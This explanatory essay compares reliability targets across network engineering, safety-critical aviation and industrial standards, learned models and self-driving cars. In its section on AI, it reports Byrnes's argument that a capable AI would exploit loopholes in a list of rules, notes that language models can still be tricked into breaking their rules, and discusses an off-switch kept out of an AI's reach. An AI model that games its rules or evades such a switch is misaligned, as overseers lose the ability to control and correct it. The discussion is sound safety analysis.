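Google measured the effect on two of its backbone networks by sending automatic test messages between regions for six months, ending in mid-2023. Ordinary TCP retries, together with software that opened a new connection after 20 seconds without progress, removed only 15 to 42 percent of the underlying network's outage time. They made outages longer for a few pairs of regions, because TCP waits longer after each failed attempt. If a fault lasts 40 seconds, a connection that retried just before it ended may not retry again until almost 80 seconds after the fault began. Adding Protective ReRoute increased the reduction to between 63 and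 84 percent, which Wetherall and colleagues equate to a gain of 0.4 to 0.8 nines. An 84 percent reduction would raise a network's availability from 99 to 99.84 percent, although Google keeps its actual availability confidential.

In later slides, also titled *Improving Network Availability with Protective ReRoute (PRR)*, Cheng (2025) gives a reduction of 93 percent for Google's wide-area network. Moreno and Wang (2025), in *Google Cloud Networking under the hood*, say the technique avoids up to 8 in 10 of the outages that slow or failed routing repairs would have caused. The 2023 study doesn't support that claim, because it measured the total length of outages, which could fall by 84 percent even if every outage still occurred.

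Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba make a more basic criticism in *ZooRoute*, which is that Protective ReRoute works by trial and error, so the new path may have failed too. Their own system tests paths continuously and moves traffic to one it recently found to be healthy. They report 93.19 percent less outage time over 26 months. Both companies measured their own systems on their own networks, so the figures do not show which method is better. Both agree that a retry is far more useful if it takes a different path.

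Rerouting still needs a working path. When a cut fibre removed much of one region's capacity, losses on Google's underlying network peaked at 70 percent, and Protective ReRoute reduced the peak only to 14 percent.

### When there is no time

In a telephone call, a repaired packet is useless if it arrives after the listener should have heard it. Saltzer and colleagues recommend playing damaged sound, or silence, and carrying on. If the gap matters, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. With a recorded message, the listener can't ask for a repeat but a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter, so the network should resend what it loses.

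Recovery may also take longer than the fault itself. Sun and colleagues describe a gaming company whose servers exchanged regular signals to show that they were running. A faulty switch card interrupted the network for 18 seconds, long enough for three signals in a row to go missing. The company's software then treated a remote server as failed and moved its players to a backup. Service took 11 minutes to recover fully, and more than 2,000 players lost their connections. If the software had waited a little longer, most of them might have noticed only a short freeze.

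### Spending an error budget

Operators of large online services have built a management method on the idea that users can tolerate some failures. At Google, site reliability engineers keep services running and help decide how reliable they should be. Google engineers quoted in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* credit Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the discipline, with the insight that 100 percent reliability is the wrong target for almost any service.

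One reason not to keep making a service more reliable is cost. Google says that an improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before it, and engineers who work on it are not building anything new. The benefit also shrinks. For a service with $1 million in revenue whose requests are all worth the same, going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent reliability brings in another $900. Users whose phones or connections work only 99 percent of the time may not notice the difference. For them, going from 99.99 to 99.999 percent prevents about one failure in every 11,000 requests.

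So the engineers and the product's managers agree on a lower target, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* calls a service level objective. The failures that the target allows are the error budget:

$$\text{error budget} = (1 - \text{target}) \times \text{total time or requests}$$

A target of 99.9 percent over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail 75,000 of the month's 75 million and still meet the target. If traffic is steady and a faulty release makes a fifth of requests fail for an hour, that is equivalent to 12 minutes of complete outage, or 28 percent of the allowance. A 35-minute complete outage later that month would then exceed the allowance.

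Google normally sets the error budget by the quarter. Developers may release new versions while some of it remains. If it runs out, releases stop and the team works on testing and reliability until the service is back within its target. Failures elsewhere, such as a network outage, also count against the budget. Developers therefore have their own reason to be careful, and the engineers have no grounds for blocking a release merely because it might cause an error.

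This is a sensible way to run a video site, but it is less convincing as a general account of reliability, because a request counts against the budget only if the monitoring system detects the failure. If a shop's website promptly displays last month's prices, the monitoring system may well record a success.

### The wrong answer that looks right

An answer that looks right triggers no retry, however many attempts the system allows. Suppose that each attempt produces a detected error with probability d and a silent error with probability s, and that the system tries again until it detects no error. If these probabilities stay the same from one attempt to the next, the share of final answers that are wrong is

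$$\frac{s}{1 - d}$$

Suppose a system is right 99 percent of the time and retries whenever its checks detect an error. If the checks detect 99 of every 100 errors, retrying reduces the share of wrong answers from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. If they detect only half, about 0.5 percent stay wrong, and if they detect none, the error rate remains 1 percent. After the first few attempts, more retries hardly change these results, so at this initial error rate, further improvement requires better checks.

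Errors in copying a file are unusually easy to detect, because the right result exists before the work begins and a short checksum is enough to compare the copy with it. Most software produces something new, such as a route, a price or a diagnosis, so there is no existing correct result to check it against. The ARPANET's routers accepted Harvard's false report of zero delay because they had no true figure to compare it with.

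Sometimes another record can take the place of the original. In an example from Saltzer and colleagues, bank auditors can discover a withdrawal from the wrong account whether a clerk or a computer caused it. The audit takes time, but the bank can usually put the money back. Nobody discovers an invented reference, like those in the Deloitte Australia report, unless they try to look it up.

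## How safety-critical engineering sets the tolerable failure rate

A plane crash, unlike a mistaken bank withdrawal, cannot be reversed, so the engineers who build flight computers, train controls and reactor shutdown systems start from the harm that one failure could do. They use that to set the highest failure rate they can accept, and they have to convince a regulator that the system meets it before anyone's life depends on the system. The rate is fairly easy to derive, but it is often impossible to show by measurement that software meets it.

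### One in a billion

Aircraft makers list the ways faults could affect an aircraft, such as a loss of all braking or a false stall warning. They sort these "failure conditions" by severity, and each class has its own limit on how likely a condition may be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current American guidance on showing that a large aircraft meets these limits.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
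|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Passengers' screens go dark | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 flight hours | D |
| Major | Smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, a few people badly hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million flight hours | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | A |

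The letters are the software levels of DO-178C, the standard that aircraft makers follow when developing airborne software. The rules also require that no single failure, however rare, can cause a catastrophic condition.

To reach the figure of one in a billion, the International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of suffering a given failure within 30 years. If all 100 conditions occurred as often as the limit allows, the fleet would have about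 ten such accidents in that time.

### Two scales for industrial equipment

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety equipment that relies on electronics and software. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (quoted in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*). The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and sets two ranges of tolerable failure for each.

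| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The chance of failing when needed applies to equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly rate applies to equipment that acts more often or continuously. Summaries of the standard sometimes confuse the two, although the numbers differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A shutdown system that is needed once a year and fails one time in 1,000 fails dangerously about once in 8.8 million hours, which is close to the boundary between SIL 2 and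 SIL 3 on either scale.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would run out of control once every 10 years, and the company will accept one explosion every 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which calls for SIL 3. If the company adds a mechanical relief valve that prevents 99 explosions in 100, and the valve and the shutdown system fail independently, the shutdown system may fail once in every 20 times, and SIL 1 is enough.

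Reliability of 99 percent can be good enough even for equipment that protects lives. A shutdown system that works 99 times in 100 meets SIL 1, because the plant seldom needs it and other safeguards also reduce the risk. But a controller that runs all the time and fails dangerously in one hour out of 100 fails 1,000 times too often to meet SIL 1.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose that a system passes n trials without a failure. If its true chance of failing is p per trial, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that survives is the 95 percent upper bound:

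$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a claim of 99 percent reliability, testers need about 300 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 470 in all. Supporting 99.999 percent takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for a program that a computer can run thousands of times an hour.

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count hours of operation instead of trials. Showing a failure rate of no more than one in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years.

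Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, they calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to occur with one unit running, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel.

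A possible shortcut is to fix each fault as testing reveals it and extrapolate the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98 percent of its inputs after the first repair but on only 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would bring it within the target. But at ten inputs a second, finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why fixing faults improves reliability less and less. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testing also becomes less efficient. After 40 failures of one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

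They also give a rule for someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 99 percent chance of surviving the next ten hours and a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer who has tested it for only 1,000 hours can give it even odds of surviving another million only if they believed in something close to that figure before the test.

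An exception is a system that receives one input a day, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli's formula then reduces the testing time to 1.3 years, but they exclude such systems because a flight computer takes ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one important case, though probably not in all.

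Cheaper computing has also made it possible to simulate very long tests, as Littlewood and Strigini accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looked back on their earlier paper. That leaves doubt about the simulator and about the program that decides whether each answer was right. They also denied others' claim that they had set a universal limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What engineers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can afford.

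### What engineers do instead

Engineers cannot test a system for 340,000 years, so they assemble other kinds of evidence. They begin by specifying what the system must do and under what conditions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims about dependability because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

In a hazard analysis, engineers work backwards from each possible accident to the faults that could cause it, or forwards from each part's failure to its effects. Where one failure could do too much harm, they add a backup. Two independent units that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, but two copies of one program contain the same bugs and may fail together. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the predecessor of its current guidance, warned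 that a safe design usually combines two or more protective techniques because one is seldom enough.

DO-178C, a 2011 standard, governs how programmers write and check aircraft software. It sets 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D. At Level A, developers must trace the code to written requirements, and people who didn't do the work must check much of it. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the reversers that slow an aircraft on the runway open only when the wheels are turning and the pilot has pulled a lever. Testers need one case in which both conditions are true, one in which only the wheels are turning, and one in which only the lever has been pulled.

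Engineers can go further and prove mathematically that the program will always have certain properties. A proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot do for a large program. Littlewood and Strigini caution that the proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings. If the description treats turning wheels as the sign that an aircraft has landed, even a correct proof won't ensure that the program detects a landing in which the wheels skid along a wet runway without turning.

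Designers can also rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get some of it from a separate system.

### Compliance is not a failure rate

None of this work produces a measured failure rate, and DO-178C does not require one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage explaining that, when the standard was written, its drafters had no confidence in the results of the available prediction methods. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased an earlier version of the standard as requiring a very low failure probability but, because nobody could prove it had been achieved, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification", though some readers called this paraphrase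 a caricature.

Their objection has a calculation behind it. Suppose that a development method has produced n systems and that all of them met their targets. For someone with no other information, the chance that the next one will do so is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

If a development method has met its reliability target on all ten earlier systems, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 92 percent chance that it will do so on the next. Reaching 99 percent takes 98 successes in a row, and few methods have a record that long on comparable systems. Most of the earlier systems have also flown far too little to show whether they met a one-in-a-billion target.

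Defenders of DO-178C's approach have used the same mathematics to argue that regulators are right not to demand a demonstration that nobody can give. Littlewood and Strigini question how anyone could decide which set of practices gives better assurance without using probabilities. In 2011, they were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL allows them to claim. Nobody was systematically collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Ashmore adds that engineers who merely follow a standard when they could measure reliability may miss chances to reduce the risk.

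The best argument for process evidence may be the 2011 paper's idea that careful development makes a program more likely to have no dangerous faults at all, which is different from having a low failure rate. If an assessor is justifiably 99 percent sure that a flight program has no such faults, the chance that it ever causes a disaster is at most 1 percent, however long the fleet flies. A program that fails once in a billion hours has about a 10 percent chance of failing during the 100 million hours in the example of 1,000 aircraft. For a fleet that flies for decades, 99 percent confidence that the program has no dangerous faults therefore gives more assurance than a failure rate of one in a billion hours. But the assessor still needs grounds for that confidence, and a good record on ten earlier projects is not enough.

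### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The software met its requirements, so more testing of the code against them would not have found the problem.

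Boeing had made the mistake earlier, in the hazard analysis, when it rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" on the assumption that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. During development, Boeing raised the maximum tailplane movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the rating. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out reliance on a single sensor.

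The 387 aircraft in service had been flying for at most 22 months when regulators grounded them. Even if all of them had flown nonstop for all 22 months, they would have logged about 6 million hours. Two crashes in that time would be a rate more than 300 times the limit for catastrophic conditions.

However, the failure may have stayed within the limit for "major" conditions, the class Boeing gave it. That limit allows ten failures per million flight hours. MCAS is known to have misfired three times, on the two flights that crashed and on the flight before the first crash, when the crew regained control. Even if the fleet flew only a million hours, that would be three false activations per million hours.

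The case supports the objection that compliance does not guarantee safety, but measuring the failure rate would not have been enough either, because Boeing would have compared it with the wrong limit. Numbers were useful for estimating the risk of further crashes. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

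The corrected MCAS compares both sensors. Congress also changed the certification law in 2020, and the FAA's current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them, as Congress instructed. The disaster shows how much the process depends on the people who write the requirements and rate the hazards. A single disaster does not show how well the process works on average, however, and airliners with software certified in this way have flown for decades with few fatal accidents traced to that software.

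### Whether the method reaches AI

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticised people worried about AI for rejecting the safety practices of other fields. He wanted hundreds of pages of requirements specifying behaviour and acceptable error tolerances. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026), which is partly a reply to Achiam, argues that nobody could write those requirements for the most ambitious kind of AI. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, previously spent several years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of a solar probe.

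Byrnes's former colleagues knew what their equipment had to do and what temperatures, vibrations and loads it would face. They could predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They took many measurements in tests and compared them with those predictions, because a mismatch would reveal something nobody had thought of. This let a team build a device that worked the first time in the sun's corona, where a trial run was impossible.

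He contrasts this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever capable people can. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented it. An AI in that role would be valuable because it did things its makers had not imagined, in a world that might have changed a lot since they tested it.

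Byrnes argues that these practices are still the bare minimum for AI companies, because there may be no second attempt after powerful AIs first act freely. He supposes that a specification would have to describe an AI's motives rather than its actions, and says he does not know how to write one.

One commenter suggested aiming at narrower tasks, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time, and noted that vehicle engineers don't solve every problem that cars cause in society. Byrnes compared this plan to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour and then driving it fast through cold rain. He accepts that a language model might reach 99.99 percent on a specific task in a specific situation, but he doubts its robustness, because nobody has yet built one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.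 Robustness matters more for some jobs than for others. A model that sorts one firm's invoices may receive few inputs unlike those it was tested on, so the commenter's plan looks sound for that job.

Another commenter, who had worked on highly reliable distributed systems, noted that a data centre would run many copies of an AI. If 99.9 percent of them behaved well, making the whole system reliable would be like building a reliable institution out of unreliable people. Having many copies helps only if they do not all fail together, which is hard to assume when they had the same training.

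Others proposed specifying only what the system must not do. One cited Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, in which engineers list unwanted outcomes and the situations that could lead to them. If lightning must not strike a device, the designers treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent. Another commenter thought existing law was a good starting point for such a list. Byrnes had already considered that idea in his essay and argued that a capable AI held to the letter of a list would find loopholes. If it could reliably follow the spirit of a list, the single entry "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

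His argument works better against laws than against physical limits. Another commenter suggested a switch that cuts the power to the AI's data centre and is out of the AI's reach. Engineers can specify and test such a switch, as they do with a reactor's shutdown system. Deciding when to use it is harder. A pressure gauge can trigger a reactor shutdown, but no instrument measures whether a company is about to break the law.

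### Standards for learned models

Today's learned models raise a milder form of Byrnes's problem. A carmaker can require a camera system to detect pedestrians, but it uses a learned model because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like in an image. Tracing code to requirements therefore reveals little about whether the system will detect them. A few images may also exercise every line of the code, even if the system can't recognise a person in the dark.

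Standards bodies have only begun to fill this gap. In 2025, a joint American and European committee was still drafting a development standard for AI in aviation. That November, the European regulator, EASA, opened its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI to public comment, with the comment period running into early 2026. EASA's 2024 guidance covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later.

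Road vehicles were somewhat further ahead. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in cars, appeared in December 2024. Developers who follow it define the conditions of use, manage their training and test data, and make a case that the remaining risk is acceptable. In industry, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against that at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how to use AI in safety functions but has no binding requirements. A successor with requirements was in preparation in 2025. Following any of these documents, like following DO-178C, does not measure a failure rate.

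In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the American think tank New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) concludes that current models are not fit to run safety-critical systems unsupervised. He wants them to be accurate and to give the same output whenever the input is the same. He quotes a 2025 report from the US National Academies, which describes the gap between 95 percent and ten nines (99.99999999 percent) as "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

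One of Carchidi's examples is a set of tests from 2024 in which programs had to plan how to stack blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems but only 23.6 percent of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a planner that follows written rules, solved all of them. The scores are weak evidence about newer models, but they show how a high average can hide a steep decline on harder cases. The planner's perfect score also depends on a complete formal description of the blocks and the permitted moves, which few real tasks have. Consistency is also not enough by itself, since MCAS responded consistently to a false reading. Carchidi recommends that the American government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in combining learned models with written rules.

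He also considers the objection that learned models will always make errors, so engineers should isolate them to stop the errors spreading. He answers that a model loses most of its value if its outputs no longer matter to the system's function. He underrates what an isolated model can do. For example, a learned model could adjust a chemical reactor to save energy while a separate shutdown system monitors the temperature and pressure. If one adjustment in 100 is poor, the company loses some of the savings, and the shutdown system prevents most of the explosions that a bad adjustment could cause. The safety level required of the shutdown system then depends on how often the model's errors would trigger it. This arrangement works only where simple instruments can recognise an unsafe state, as they can in a reactor but usually cannot in medical diagnosis.

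## Whether it is enough to beat what the system replaces

The aviation limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours applies to a flight computer regardless of what it replaces. Supporters of the comparative view think such fixed limits are the wrong test for most software. They count an imperfect system as an improvement if its total harm and cost are lower than those of the alternative, which may be a person, an older program or leaving the job undone.

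### Break-even reliability

Leaving the job undone is the simplest alternative, because it gains and loses nothing. If a success is worth v and a failure costs c, a system that succeeds with probability p gains an average of pv − (1 − p)c per task. The break-even reliability is the success rate at which this average is zero:

$$p^* = \frac{c}{v + c}$$

Suppose that each success is worth $10.

| Loss from one failure | Break-even reliability | Average result per task at 99 percent |
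|---|---|---|
| $100 | 91 percent | Gain of $8.90 |
| $1,000 | 99 percent (more exactly, 99.01) | Loss of $0.10 |
| $1,000,000 | 99.999 percent | Loss of $9,990.10 |

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, said in January 2026 that some tasks need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. It was referring to tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. Under the formula, 98 percent is the break-even point when a failure costs 49 times as much as a success brings in. An error usually costs less if somebody can catch it early, so a lower success rate is enough.

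The formula uses averages, so it suits a large bank better than a small firm. Suppose a failure costs $1 million and the system fails once in 200,000 tasks. If a firm makes about $5 per task on average, including the cost of failures, the system is well past break-even. But a firm that starts with no savings has a 39 percent chance of having its first failure before it has earned the $1 million to pay for it.

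Usually the alternative also makes mistakes. To compare two imperfect systems, add the running cost k of each to what its failures cost, remembering that a failure also forgoes the gain v:

$$\text{cost per task} = k + (1 - p)(v + c)$$

Say a clerk costs $5 per task, gets 97 percent right and makes mistakes that cost $100 each. A program costs 10 cents per task and gets 99 percent right, but its mistakes cost $1,000 each because nobody notices them for months. With v still at $10, the clerk costs $8.30 per task and the program $10.20. The program is the worse choice even though it makes a third as many mistakes. It would have to be right 99.2 percent of the time to match the clerk. If its mistakes cost only $100 each, it would match the clerk at 92.5 percent, so a program less accurate than the clerk could still be the better choice.

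### How many miles show that a car is safer

Self-driving cars are the best-studied case, partly because governments already count human drivers' crashes. Even so, it is hard to show that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock used the 3/n rule to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

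That assumes a perfect record. If the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, testers need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars are safer. The same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. For a 5 percent improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles. The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement, so smaller improvements are much harder to prove.

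Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20 percent improvement in the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale, and that some uncertainty would remain even with simulation and other methods.

### The cost of waiting

If nobody can prove in advance that self-driving cars are safer, regulators have to decide how long to hold them back. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Kalra and Groves that estimates American road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions. In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars have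 saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000, even though buyers adopt the late ones faster. Waiting did not save more lives over the long term under any of the assumptions they tried.

The result depends heavily on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves assume that the cars learn from miles on the road, so cars released early become nearly perfect five years before regulators release the later ones. If developers could make the same progress with small test fleets and simulators, regulators could release nearly perfect cars in 2035, and fewer people would die because of the wait. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, during the research. RAND says that neither he nor the companies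 he had worked for influenced it.

Crashes have since ended two driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its data page (Waymo, 2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March and gives crash rates for its cars and for human drivers, regardless of fault. The best outside check on these figures is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The preprint covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

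| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94 percent |
| Waymo | Any airbag opens | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82 percent |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82 percent |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68 percent |
| Teoh and colleagues | The same, with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81 percent |

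The 94 percent figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 50 that human drivers would have had. A count of three has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 83 to 99 percent. In the IIHS study, the interval for the reduction in all police-reportable crashes is 60 to 75 percent.

Waymo has also published peer-reviewed results covering its first 56.7 million driverless miles (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's summary of the paper reports 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85 percent reduction in serious injuries.

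All of these results depend on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the benchmark to account for a government estimate that 32 percent are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 73 percent instead of 82.

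To account for underreporting by human drivers, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 78 percent would not have been reported. This test is subjective, but it does not require guessing how many crashes human drivers leave unreported.

The choice of roads matters even more. For San Francisco, human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in the one by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because the IIHS benchmark averages over the whole urban area, while Waymo's is weighted towards the busy streets its taxis use. The estimated reduction is large with both methods, at 90 percent with Waymo's and about 76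 percent with the IIHS one.

The IIHS study isn't fully independent. It uses Waymo's mileage figures, as any such study must, because no national rule requires companies to publish mileage and other companies release little or none. Two of its three authors also helped Waymo researchers write Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), *RAVE checklist*, which recommends how to make these comparisons. But the IIHS team collected its own benchmark and judged the crashes itself. Its findings on injuries agree with Waymo's, which is good evidence that the cars crash less than people do on the same kinds of street.

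The evidence is limited. As Quartz (2026) notes, Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and its benchmark includes no city with much snow. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it says its cars have not driven far enough. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths over the same distance. A fleet with that death rate would have a 9 percent chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record of no deaths would not settle whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers.

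Empty cars account for some of the reduction in injuries. In the IIHS sample, the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 police-reportable crashes. No one was injured in 25 of those 31, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo car. But airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

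### Which human driver

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41 percent of fatal crashes. A car that only matched the average would therefore be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. If sober, attentive drivers have half the average injury rate, Waymo's 82 percent reduction becomes 64 percent when compared with them.

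The right comparison depends on who would otherwise be driving. A passenger who takes a robotaxi instead of a regular taxi gives up a professional driver who is probably sober, while a passenger who would have driven home drunk gains far more than the average. Waymo says there is no adequate public data on taxi drivers. It can partly answer the related objection that its cars are safer only because they are newer. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent lower than for recent human-driven models.

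Alyssa Vance gave a much higher estimate of human drivers' reliability in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), when self-driving cars seemed stuck in testing. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If drivers make 100 decisions per mile, they make a fatal mistake about once in 10 billion decisions. Vance compared this with a text-generating model that researchers had made 99.997 percent reliable, and concluded that people's error rate was about five orders of magnitude lower.

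Nobody has measured how many decisions drivers make per mile. The assumed 100 would mean one decision every 1.2 seconds at 30 miles an hour. If drivers make only one real decision per mile, they fail once in 100 million decisions, but if every small correction of the steering wheel counts and there are 10,000 per mile, they fail once in a trillion. So the estimate can gain or lose several nines depending on what counts as a decision.

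At 100 decisions per mile, Waymo's data imply that people have a serious crash about once in 440 million decisions and Waymo's cars about once in 7 billion. If both cover the same roads, the ratio of about 17 to 1 doesn't depend on how many decisions per mile we assume. That assumption does affect a comparison with a model that writes text, because one generated passage isn't equivalent to the 1.2 seconds of driving that each decision covers.

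Commenters on Vance's post made a stronger objection, that few driving decisions are matters of life and death. A driver who drifts out of lane can steer back, and other drivers can brake. If only one wrong decision in a million led to a death, Vance's figure would mean that drivers decide wrongly once in 10,000 times, which is 99.99 percent reliability. The death rate reflects drivers' reliability, their chances to recover from mistakes, and a century of engineering work on roads and vehicles, which one commenter thought deserved some credit. Another noted that people slow down when they see something they don't understand, which a test of classification accuracy doesn't measure.

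Others thought that the examples favoured people, because jobs have evolved around the mistakes people make, and a task at which people often failed disastrously would not exist in its present form. That weakens Vance's estimate as a measure of human ability, but it doesn't make the task easier for a machine, which has to do it in the form people have given it. These objections also don't refute Vance's broader warning that good average performance can hide terrible results in rare situations.

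### People in office and software work

Outside transport, the human error rate is often unknown. METR has some data on software and research tasks because it paid skilled professionals to attempt them. It bases a task's length on how long the successful attempts took. A 2026 analysis, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, uses the professionals' attempts to compare people with AI agents.

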